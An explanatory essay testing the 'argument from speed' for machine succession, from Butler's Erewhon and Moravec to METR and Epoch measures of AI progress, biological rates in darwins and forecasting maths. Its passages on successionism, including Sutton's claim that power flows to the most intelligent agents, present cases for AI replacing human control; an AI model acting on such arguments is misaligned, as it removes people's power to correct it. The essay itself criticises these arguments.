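# Does Faster Improvement in a Technology Justify Preferring It to Slower Alternatives?

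## What the argument from speed claims and where it began

The argument from speed is the claim that people should prefer one system to another, or let it replace the other, because it improves faster. Most versions compare machines with human beings, or with living things in general. Engineers can redesign a machine within a year or two, while evolution takes many generations to change a species. Some writers infer from this that machines should take over humanity's current leading role on Earth. Succession means the passing of that role to artificial or radically altered beings, whether or not humanity dies out. Successionism is the view that succession would be good, or that preventing it would be wrong.

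### Samuel Butler's machines

The comparison of speeds is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in his twenties who later became a novelist. Butler compares the lever, which he takes for the ancestor of every machine, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time. He sees "gigantic strides" between the two, in contrast to the "slow progress" of animals and plants, and asks where the movement will end. He answers that people are making their own successors. Every day they make machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves, and he predicts that humans will in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

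Butler had been reading Charles Darwin, and the letter borrows Darwin's central idea. In natural selection, living things with useful inherited differences survive and breed more than others, so those differences spread. Butler (1914), in *Canterbury Pieces*, a collection of his New Zealand journalism, illustrates this with the cats that came to the colony with European settlers. In a famine, the weak and slow-witted cats die, the strong and cunning ones breed, and the stock gradually improves. Darwin praised this sketch as a clear and accurate view of his theory. Butler thinks machines are similarly selected for their usefulness to people, who keep and copy the designs that serve them.

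In a note to the letter, Butler writes that human selection acts more promptly than natural selection, but that natural selection is surer, because people make mistakes and nature in the long run makes none. Biologists today would reject that claim about nature. Still, on Butler's own account, the human selection that makes machines improve quickly also lets in more errors.

Butler says the machines' supremacy is simply a question of time, yet he calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If nobody could carry this out, he answers, then people are already slaves. The ending is odd because he has already granted that the future machines would be better than us. They would have more self-control, feel no envy or greed, and treat their human dependants kindly.

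Butler expanded the letter twice, eventually turning it into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a traveller finds a hidden country whose people long ago gave up most of their machinery and are horrified by his watch. The chapters give extracts from *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Its writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and notes that machines have made their great advance in the last thousand, which is one twenty-thousandth of that time. Since the world may well last another twenty million years, he asks what machines could not become by then.

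He says he fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else, not any machine now in existence. He wants people to check the movement "while we can still check it" by destroying the more advanced machines already in use, though he admits these are harmless. He expects no matching growth in human powers, and he doubts it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. He treats speed as a reason to act early, because faster change leaves less time in which anyone can still stop it.

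The treatise's closing chapter, *The Machines*, acknowledges that a sudden end to steam power would bring anarchy, as if the population had doubled overnight with no increase in food. It also makes a fairly good case for giving in to the machines. The change would be so gradual that nobody's pride would suffer much, and machines would look after people as people look after their animals. Most people would accept any arrangement that brought them better food and clothing at a lower price, and it would be foolish to refuse a real gain merely because someone else gains more.

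His only objection to this is revulsion. He says he shrinks from the thought that anything could supersede his race, just as he would from the thought that his remotest ancestors were not human. Readers in 1872 would have seen the joke, since Darwin had argued that their ancestors were not human. If horror misleads us about our origins, it is also a poor guide to what should succeed us. The treatise still persuades the Erewhonians. He asks them to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years, though he privately wanted five hundred, and they break their machines.

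By his own account, Butler meant little of this. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the idea that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had worked it out for fun and to show how plausible a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition. In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". His disclaimer to Darwin may be a little too strong, since he revered Darwin, who might have taken the chapters for mockery. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators have never agreed on whether Butler set out to support Darwin or to criticise him. Either way, Butler is a poor choice to cite as a prophet of machines supplanting humanity.

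His arguments can still be examined apart from his intentions, and Atmore (2014) does so one by one in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*. Most of them aim to show that machines could have something like life or consciousness, because they act with apparent purpose, signal to each other and take part in making other machines. Atmore warns that such analogies are seductive and can draw attention away from the thing under study. Atmore does not list speed as a separate argument, but the treatise uses it to move from the claim that machines might one day think to the claim that they soon or surely will. The second claim requires evidence about the rate of improvement, and the Erewhonian author offers only the word "strides", with no measurement.

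### Machines as limbs

Butler also wrote the best early reply to his own argument. He sent "Lucubratio Ebria" from England to the *Press*, which printed it on 29 July 1865. Writing as a man who has had a late glass of whisky, he says that a previous correspondent, in fact Butler himself, was mistaken. He argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, rather than a rival species.

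Butler's account starts with an ape that picks up a stick. The stick helps the ape stand upright, then serves as a weapon and later as a lever, and the mind grows along with the reach of the hand. By the nineteenth century, a man keeps his memory in his pocket-book, and Butler describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Bees, by contrast, have an elaborate civilisation but no hands, and they never learned to add tools to their bodies, so to human eyes they look the same from century to century. Butler thinks that without tools, people would have advanced no faster than other animals.

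If that is right, there are no longer two separate speeds to compare. The rapid progress of machines is the rapid progress of human beings, so it makes no sense to ask whether people should step aside for it. Butler valued the idea enough to put it into *Erewhon* as the one serious answer to the machine-breakers, and the Critical Posthumanism Network reads it as an early form of the view that people and their technology shape each other.

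Butler saw that not every human can afford limbs of this sort. A rich man can travel from New Zealand to England whenever he likes, while a poor man's legs keep him within narrow limits, so the sharpest physical division within humanity now runs between rich and poor. Butler proposes, deadpan, to measure people by the horse-power they can afford to set in motion. He does not say that the thousand-horse man is *better* than the one-horse man, only that he is more highly organised. The version in *The Machines* adds the worry that if machines make everyone's powers more equal, they also ease the pressure of competition, and the human body may waste away until little is left but a soul and its mechanism.

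The comparison to a limb suits a spade very well, but it suits a machine less well the more that machine chooses its own course. The 1863 letter had already singled out the "self-acting" power that people were building into machines. Whether a fast-improving machine is somebody's limb or rival depends on who directs it, and its rate of improvement does not settle that question.

### The argument in five steps

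Today's successionists start from the same contrast as Butler's machine-breakers and draw the opposite conclusion. Where the Erewhonians say "stop them while you can", the successionist says "let them through". Written out in full, the modern argument runs like this:

1. Machines improve faster than people at some task.
2. So machines will overtake people at that task.
3. What is more advanced is better.
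4. The better should take the place of the worse, and the sooner the better.
5. So people should not hold the machines back.

Each step needs its own support, and the following sections test them in turn. Speakers and essayists usually put all the steps in a single sentence, so it helps to see what each one adds.

The argument's first step is about a rate. Something's level is how good it is now, and its rate is how quickly that level is changing. A beginner who goes from typing 20 words a minute to 40 in a year has a higher rate than a professional who stays at 90, but a much lower level. When growth is by a constant factor, people often express the rate as a doubling time, which is how long the measured quantity takes to double. A machine that sorts 100 parcels an hour this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after has a doubling time of one year. Any such figure describes one measured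 quantity over one period, so "machines improve faster" is too vague to be true or false until somebody names the task and the measure.

A rate of improvement alone cannot show that machines will overtake people. One also has to know how far behind the machine starts, how long its rate will hold, and whether the task has a ceiling. The beginner at the keyboard will pass the professional after two more years if she keeps doubling her speed, but she never will if her fingers reach their limit at 70 words a minute. The Erewhonian author has none of these numbers. He points to a thousand years of progress and is convinced that it will continue over the next twenty million.

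The claim that "more advanced is better" is the argument's first value judgment. "Advanced" can mean complicated, powerful, recent, or good at some task, and a thing can be any of these without being worth having. Butler's thousand-horse man is the standing counterexample. Anyone defending the claim has to say which sense they mean and why being advanced in that sense makes a thing better.

The next step combines two demands. The first is that the better thing should *replace* the worse, not exist alongside it. Butler imagined that watches might one day drive out clocks, and nobody would mourn the clocks. People, unlike clocks, have moral status, which means they matter morally for their own sake. Dogs have it too, which is why kicking a dog wrongs the dog and not only its owner. The successors' moral status is also in question. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the novelist George Eliot, who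 in 1879 pictured a planet of machines that perform every intricate act of human language with no consciousness there "even to enjoy the silence". If such machines replaced us, their superior performance would benefit nobody. The second demand is that the replacement happen quickly. Someone can welcome a change and still see no reason to hurry it, so "the sooner the better" needs a separate argument from the one for the change.

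Even if the outcome would be good, it does not follow that people should not hold the machines back. That conclusion assumes that somebody can recognise the good outcome in advance, and that people lose nothing important by giving up their power to correct a mistake. The argument of the treatise in *Erewhon* depends on the importance of that power. Its author would rather act too early against harmless machines than find out too late that he cannot stop the harmful ones.

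Butler's pieces depart from the modern argument at different steps. The 1863 letter accepts that machines will overtake people and even become finer creatures, but refuses to let them take over. The Erewhonian treatise also accepts the overtaking, but distrusts the machines' morals and treats their speed as the best reason for holding them back. "Lucubratio Ebria" first denies that there are two competitors, and later denies that being more highly organised makes something better. All three start from the same contrast between quick machines and slow animals. That contrast is compatible with smashing the machines, surrendering to them or treating them as extensions of ourselves, like an umbrella, so the choice between these courses must rest on something else.

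### Prediction, merit and the right to rule

Much of the argument's pull comes from the fact that "it improves faster" can do three quite different jobs.

The argument from speed can serve as a prediction about future quality. An employer reasons this way, often soundly, when choosing a fast learner over a slightly more skilled candidate who learns more slowly. The rate of improvement is evidence for the prediction, and its strength depends on how steady the trend has been and how far ahead one wants to look. The prediction also has the merit that later facts can prove it wrong.

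People can also mistake speed for a sign of merit. We admire people who learn fast because quick learning usually comes from talent or hard work. It is less clear who deserves admiration when a machine improves quickly. In Butler's letter, people make the improvements, so the engineers would deserve the credit for the "gigantic strides". If a machine improved itself, its speed would be evidence of its abilities but not much evidence of its aims, since people can also get better at doing harm.

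The boldest use of the argument claims that improving faster gives something the right to rule over whatever improves more slowly. Few people would accept this anywhere else. An apprentice who learns more quickly than the owner of the workshop does not come to own the workshop. Butler, though he is joking, is careful on this point. He predicts that machines will "hold the real supremacy", meaning that they will have power, but never suggests that they would hold it by right. Getting from "they will rule" to "they should rule" requires a moral premise about what makes authority legitimate, which a growth curve does not provide.

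Few defenders of succession rest their case on speed alone. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues from four claims that the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists: the world has no consensus, true intelligence will eventually arrive, it will surpass present human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. None of these claims is about how fast machines improve. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues from the better lives that artificial successors might lead. Arguments like theirs would be about as strong or weak if machines improved at half the pace, so a critic who has refuted the argument from speed still has to answer them.

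## Checking what is improving, and how fast

Samuel Butler gave no measurements for his claim that machines improve faster than living things. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, later tried to support it with dates and growth curves.

### Moravec's race and Kurzweil's milestones

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a race between DNA and a newer way of passing on information, culture, which people keep in their heads, in libraries and increasingly in computers. He expects that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that culture will then no longer need human biology and DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race". He had made much the same forecast in 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, where he suggested that a "much faster process" of cultural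 and technological evolution might completely take over from mutation and natural selection.

It is hard to find a measure of improvement that applies to both machines and DNA. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) likens machines without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. Moravec expects a thousandfold increase in computer power over the following decade to give robots the senses and movement of a reptile. He calls this a "loose parallel", which is fair, since he measures computer power but judges the resemblance to reptiles without measuring it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) makes the more testable claim that the performance of AI tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster hardware. That claim gives a rate of improvement for machines but no comparable rate for DNA.

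Kurzweil measures the time between milestones, and calls the accelerating quantity the "paradigm shift rate". He set out the idea in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). According to the version in *Partisan Review* (2002), the first step in evolution took billions of years, and the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the major groups of animals appeared, took a few tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* took a few hundred thousand years, and the first steps of technology took tens of thousands. Another version, on the website Edge, includes the printing press, which took only about a century.

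Kurzweil chooses the milestones himself, with no rule for deciding whether the eye, the flower or the zip fastener counts as one. People also remember far fewer ancient inventions than recent ones. And the durations measure different things, since the one for *Homo sapiens* is the time the species took to evolve and the one for the printing press is the time people took to adopt a finished invention.

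In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil says that what grows is "order", by which he means how well something solves a problem. He grants that the problem itself still has to be defined. A bacterium and a printing press solve very different problems, so we cannot use "order" to judge which of them improved faster without a common test.

### The darwin

Biologists do have a common unit for rates of change. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed it in 1949 and called it the darwin. A trait changes at one darwin if it grows or shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.718, in a million years:

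rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average values of the trait at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Because the formula uses logarithms, it measures proportional change. If mice go from 20 grams to 22 and elephants go from 4,000 kilograms to 4,400 in the same time, both have changed at the same rate.

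The formula also works for machines. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and two years is 0.000002 million years, so the rate is 0.693 divided by 0.000002, or about 347,000 darwins. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich, 2001) recounts Haldane's estimate for the evolution of horses, which was about 40 millidarwins, or 0.04 darwins. On these figures, the chip improves more than eight million times as fast as the horse.

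This is a bad comparison because Haldane averaged the change in horses over 5 to 14 million years, while the chip's doubling time covers two years.

Even over equal intervals, the measured rate depends on which trait is measured. An animal that doubles in length, width and height has eight times the volume, so its rate in darwins is three times as high by volume as by length. Similarly, halving the width of each component on a chip lets engineers fit four times as many into the same area.

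### Why long averages look slow

In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared 512 measured rates of evolution and found that they were lower when measured over longer intervals. His figures here come from two later works, Theobald (1999), *29+ Evidences for Macroevolution*, and Reznick, Shaw and colleagues (1997), *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies*, which differ slightly on the average rate for fossils.

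| What changed | Rate in darwins | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil lineages, average | 0.6, or 0.7 to 3.7 | Theobald; Reznick and colleagues |
| Animals colonising new places, average | 370 | Theobald |
| Guppies moved to a safer stream | 3,700 to 45,000 | Reznick and colleagues |
| Selection experiments, average | 58,000 | Reznick and colleagues |
| Selection experiments, fastest | 200,000 | Reznick and colleagues |
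| Anything that doubles every two years | 347,000 | arithmetic |

The chip's rate of change is therefore from less than 2 to more than 500,000 times that of living things, depending on the row of the table. Even the modest rates in the table would transform a species if they lasted. Theobald notes that a rate of 400 darwins, kept up for 10,000 years, could turn a mouse into an elephant. Over that time, length would grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55.

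The guppies show why such rates don't last. Reznick and colleagues took fish in Trinidad from below waterfalls, where several larger species hunted them, and released them above, where they had only one small predator. With less danger of an early death, guppies can afford to mature later. After four years, males from one of the new populations matured twelve days later than males from below the falls, which is a rate of 45,000 darwins. After seven and a half years, the rate for the same trait in the same stream was only 13,900. The males had reached their new age of maturity by the fourth year and then stopped, so the longer interval spread the same burst of change over more years. (The researchers also fed the fish differently in the two tests, which accounts for some of the drop.)

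Reversals have an even stronger effect. Suppose the average beak in a population of finches grows from 10 millimetres to 10.5 in one year and shrinks back in the next. Each year's change runs at almost 49,000 darwins, but the rate over both years is zero, so fossils from only the start and end of that period would show no change.

Gingerich shows the same thing with mice. In a 23-generation experiment, D. S. Falconer bred some lines for large size and chose the parents in other lines at random. In the lines bred for size, the average change stayed close to a ninth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals in a group differ) per generation, whether Gingerich measured it over one generation or three. In the random lines, size fluctuated, and the measured rate fell steeply as the interval grew.

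Some biologists doubt that many of these rates mean anything. *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates* points out that a trait that wanders at random has no rate. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so distance divided by time gets smaller the longer the trait is measured. Neuroscience News describes a study that attributes the apparent recent speed-up of evolution to noise in the data. A measurement error too small to matter over a million years can look like rapid evolution when it is divided by only ten.

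The chip still leads, but mainly because it kept improving in the same direction for so long. In any one year, the fastest-changing animals come fairly close to the chip's rate. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies a quantity about a million times. Guppies that kept up 45,000 darwins for forty years would mature at a year old instead of two months, but the males in the experiment had stopped changing after four years. A defender of the argument from speed should therefore cite how long improvement has lasted rather than the figure of eight million times.

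### Human culture against animal evolution

Most writers also assume that people change their tools, habits and ideas much faster than their genes. Perreault (2012) tested this in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* by collecting 573 rates of change in artefacts from archaeological reports, including the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems, and comparing them with 503 rates for the bodies of animals. The artefacts changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187.

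Perreault found that cultural rates, like biological ones, fall as the interval over which they are measured lengthens. He therefore fitted a separate line to each set of rates and compared the two at equal intervals. The fitted rates are equal at an interval of about a month. Over a year, artefacts change about 50% faster than animals. Over a thousand years they change nearly six times as fast, with a typical dimension of an artefact shifting by about 42% and a typical animal trait by about 6%. Cultural change is also faster when measured per generation, taking a human generation as twenty years.

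These ratios are much smaller than the ones Kurzweil's timeline suggests. Perreault's result also gives a reason to distrust that timeline. Archaeologists can usually date recent finds more precisely than old ones, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals, and this alone makes it look faster. Kurzweil's list of milestones has the same weakness because it also divides the recent past more finely.

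Perreault thinks he may have underestimated how fast culture changes. When the artefacts at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the inhabitants changed their ways or other people moved in, so the fastest changes tend to drop out of the sample. He also warns that his results may not extend to institutions or to the performance of modern information technology. His rates record change in either direction, so thinning pot walls count as much as thickening ones, whether or not the pots became better for cooking.

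Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a different result in *The pace of modern culture* (2020). According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they studied 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked scores of traits, such as loud guitars, engine power and the space novelists gave to grief, over about fifty years. They compared the rates of change with those of Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail (Inside Science mentions a dozen animals), and found that modern culture changed at about the same pace. Leroi thinks this is because we love the familiar, so guitar rock that goes out of fashion later sounds fresh again and comes back.

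Part of the disagreement with Perreault comes from the unit of measurement. Cosmos' *modern culture actually isnt evolving that quickly* explains that Lambert's team used the haldane, which expresses change in standard deviations per generation. Suppose the average engine and the average beak both grow by 10%. If the standard deviation is about 5% for beaks and about 40% for engines, the average beak has moved almost two standard deviations and the average engine only a quarter of one. In darwins, the two changes are equal if they take the same time.

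The result also depends on which animals culture is compared with. Biologists had studied these particular animals in the hope of observing evolution, so the sample includes some that evolve quickly. The choice of artefacts may matter most. The car sample contains only models that burn fossil fuel, so it would not capture a switch to electric cars, however fast. Lambert's team accepts that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms.

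Even within pop music, the rate of change depends on what one measures. *The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) found that the sound of American hits changed continually from 1960 to 2010, but faster in some periods than in others. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (Schneider and Gros, 2019) looked at sales and found a clear acceleration, with the number of albums reaching the top of the charts rising from about a dozen a year to about 40 over three decades. The charts therefore turn over faster, but the music may not be changing any faster. Faster change is also not necessarily improvement. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* quotes the musicologist Curt Sachs, who saw in art as a whole "no progress, no regress, but simply otherness".

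### Whether AI's rival is DNA or human culture

The popular version of the argument from speed compares how fast machines improve with how fast human DNA does. Almost any technology improves faster than DNA. The bicycle, for example, has improved much faster than the human leg, but no one has proposed replacing cyclists for that reason.

People no longer depend on genetic change to get better at things. A surgeon today has practically the same genes as a surgeon of 1863, but can save patients whom the earlier surgeon would have lost, because training, instruments and drugs are much better. These are products of culture, which improves quickly, and so is AI. A fair test of whether a machine should take over surgery would therefore compare it with a surgeon who has today's training, instruments and drugs, including any AI tools that help.

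Moravec agrees that human beings already depend on culture, but points out that culture still has to pass through human brains. Each child starts almost from nothing and needs about twenty years to learn what the last generation knew, whereas engineers can copy a trained program in minutes. Machines might therefore carry the same culture forward faster than people can.

That is plausible, but it applies fully only once machines can make progress without us. Most of the evidence on how near they are comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People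 supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads.

OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully needed human intervention. The companies reported all of these figures themselves and have an obvious interest in looking good.

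*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports a less favorable independent test. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The share of the work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up a project. Imagine a project that takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI does 80% of the coding instantly, the project still takes six weeks. The company can truthfully announce that AI writes 80% of its code, but the project goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

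Higher spending also contributes to AI's rate of improvement. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year. If AI's performance still follows its hardware, as Moravec found it did in the 1990s, some of its improvement comes from people buying more computers.

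For now, much of AI's rapid improvement comes from human researchers with good tools and enormous budgets, which fits Butler's picture of machines as limbs. The picture fits less well as machines do more of the work unaided, and by Anthropic's figures their share is growing quickly. But anyone who uses the argument from speed has to show that the improvement would continue without us.

### How fast AI is improving

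The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives several doubling times for this horizon, depending on where the trend begins. The last column converts them into yearly growth.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
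|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | about 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | about 89 days | 17 times |

METR's trend since 2024 implies nearly five times as much growth in a year as its trend since 2019. If growth had been steady, the three doubling times would match. They probably differ because progress sped up. Reversals explain much of the pattern in animals, but they don't explain this difference well, because the best models' horizons have kept rising. However, a shorter period contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the result.

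In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its method and cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equal to about a month of growth at the fastest of the three rates. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The best model it had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, was already at "at least 16 hours".

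The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, shows a steadier pattern, with one acceleration around 2024 and a roughly constant pace since. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

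METR's time horizon doubles while Epoch's index adds points, but both can be right. If every 15-point gain on the index corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by the same factor, the same progress will look accelerating on METR's scale and steady on Epoch's. An index with an arbitrary zero has no meaningful doubling time, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

A third measure, performance on real research tasks, may not be rising at all. Ramez Naam (September 2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on these tasks as flat. OpenAI's account of its research intern suggests improvement. Both could be right, because a company can hand more and more routine work to its agents while their score on a set of hard problems stays the same. A flat score could mean that the models have stopped improving, or that they are improving but have not yet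 reached the pass mark.

The conditions of a test can affect a score as much as the model does. People can solve every environment in the ARC-AGI-3 test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best model 0.50% in March 2026. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is real and remarkable, but the further rise to 99.9% came from a change of software.

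Rates of improvement also shrink between the technology and its users. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang into software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Downloads are therefore a better guide than coding activity to how much faster software is improving for its users.

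### Questions to ask of a claimed rate

Suppose a company announces that its translation software is improving ten times as fast as human translators. A reader who wants to check this could ask:

- **What did the company measure?** Words per minute, errors per page and the number of customers who come back can all change at different rates. Only some of them make a translation better.
- **Over what period, and why that one?** If the trend starts just after a bad version, almost any successor will look fast. The same interval should apply to both sides.
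- **What scale is the figure on?** A fall in errors from 10% to 5% halves the errors, but it raises accuracy only from 90% to 95%.
- **Did the test stay the same?** New texts, a new scoring method or extra software can each produce a jump without a better translator.
- **Who are the human translators?** They may have been working with a paper dictionary, or with the same software as everybody else in the trade.
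- **Where did the improvement come from?** If the company tripled its budget and hired two hundred linguists, their work is part of the rate.
- **Who did the measuring?** A company's own figure can be accurate, but an outsider should be able to repeat the test.

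## Working out whether the faster improver will be the better choice

Even if a technology is improving as fast as claimed, it may not overtake its slower-improving rival, or may do so too late to be useful. Ordinary technologies, such as walnut machines, are good examples because people don't mind if one replaces another.

### The overtaking point

Suppose a farm wants to lease a walnut-shelling machine. The established machine shells 100 tonnes a year and improves by 2% a year. A new one shells only 20 tonnes a year but improves by 30% a year. Both leases include every upgrade. The overtaking point is when the new machine becomes as good as the old one.

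Let S and F be the starting levels of the slow and the fast improver, and let s and f be their yearly growth factors, here 1.02 and 1.30. After t years the levels are S × sᵗ and F × fᵗ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

ln S + t ln s = ln F + t ln f

t = ln(S / F) / (ln f − ln s)

With the farm's figures, ln(100 / 20) is 1.609 and ln 1.30 − ln 1.02 is 0.243. Dividing the first by the second shows that the new machine catches up after about 6.6 years, when both machines shell 114 tonnes a year. The table shows what happens if the new machine improves more slowly or can never shell more than 90 tonnes a year.

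| New machine's growth | Ceiling | Overtakes after | Makes up its earlier losses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | none | 6.6 years | 10.7 years |
| 10% a year | none | 21 years | 33 years |
| 30% a year | 90 tonnes | never | never |

If the new machine started at just 2 tonnes a year and grew by 30% annually, it would still overtake after about 16 years. Growth by a constant factor soon overcomes even an enormous head start, which is why the argument from speed can be so persuasive.

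A forecast of when the faster improver will catch up depends on its growth staying steady. The machine with a ceiling reaches 90 tonnes after 5.7 years and then stops, but for the first five years its record is the same as that of a machine with no ceiling. The rate of growth may also be uncertain. METR's doubling times for AI range from 89 to 196 days, depending on where the trend begins. If a system is a fifth as good as a rival that isn't improving, it would catch up in seven months at the fastest rate and fifteen months at the slowest.

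The last column of the table matters to anyone who has to commit to one machine. By the time the new machine overtakes the old one, a farm that chose it will have shelled about 350 tonnes less than a farm that chose the old one, and will need another four years to make up the difference. A farmer who plans to retire in eight years should lease the old machine, even though it will be the worse machine by then. A farmer who can change leases at any time should use the old machine for 6.6 years and then switch, so the new machine's faster improvement is a reason to watch it but not to choose it yet.

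### How well past trends predict future ones

The overtaking formula needs future growth rates, which nobody knows. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past rates predict them. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For many past dates, they used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

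Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. Someone who draws an ordinary trend line assumes the cost will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, because the next year's improvement starts from the worse level.

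The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from misestimating the drift, an error whose effect grows with the forecast horizon. With five yearly changes, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty years. With 33 yearly changes, it is about 3.6 times as large at ten years and 5.6 times as large at twenty.

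The actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although they had much less data for those forecasts.

They also found that the yearly shocks to a technology's cost grow roughly in proportion to its average rate of improvement. A fast improver is therefore about as likely as a slow one to keep getting cheaper, but its future cost is harder to predict.

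The main example is solar power. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. From 1980, the price fell by about 10% a year. Under the model, this will probably continue, with about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond then imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and on average never gets cheaper. The overtaking formula gives ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years. In their model, the chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% at that point. If the competitor's price stays fixed, their formula gives a chance of about 10% after five years and 78% after twenty. Solar could therefore overtake the competitor many years before or after the estimated date.

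Their sample leaves out technologies that failed to improve, such as nuclear power. Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the 1950s, but the cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled, and for decades American forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. The record of the 53 improvers is therefore reassuring only about a technology that has already improved.

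People who expect a trend to stop can be badly wrong too. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems, which nine teams had produced with models that inform climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and was always less than 6%. The real fall was 15% a year. Solar would need 42 years at the projected rate to catch up with a rival whose price stayed at a third of solar's starting price, but less than seven at the real rate. Many such models also assumed minimum costs, and real costs repeatedly fell below them. A claim that a technology is about to reach its limit needs evidence as much as a claim that it will keep improving.

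Way and colleagues tested their own forecasting method on past data for solar power, wind power and batteries, and most of the later costs fell inside its 95% ranges. It did less well on electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, which have a short and erratic record. The test used the amounts that manufacturers actually went on to produce, so it shows that costs follow production fairly reliably, but anyone making a real forecast would also have to predict production.

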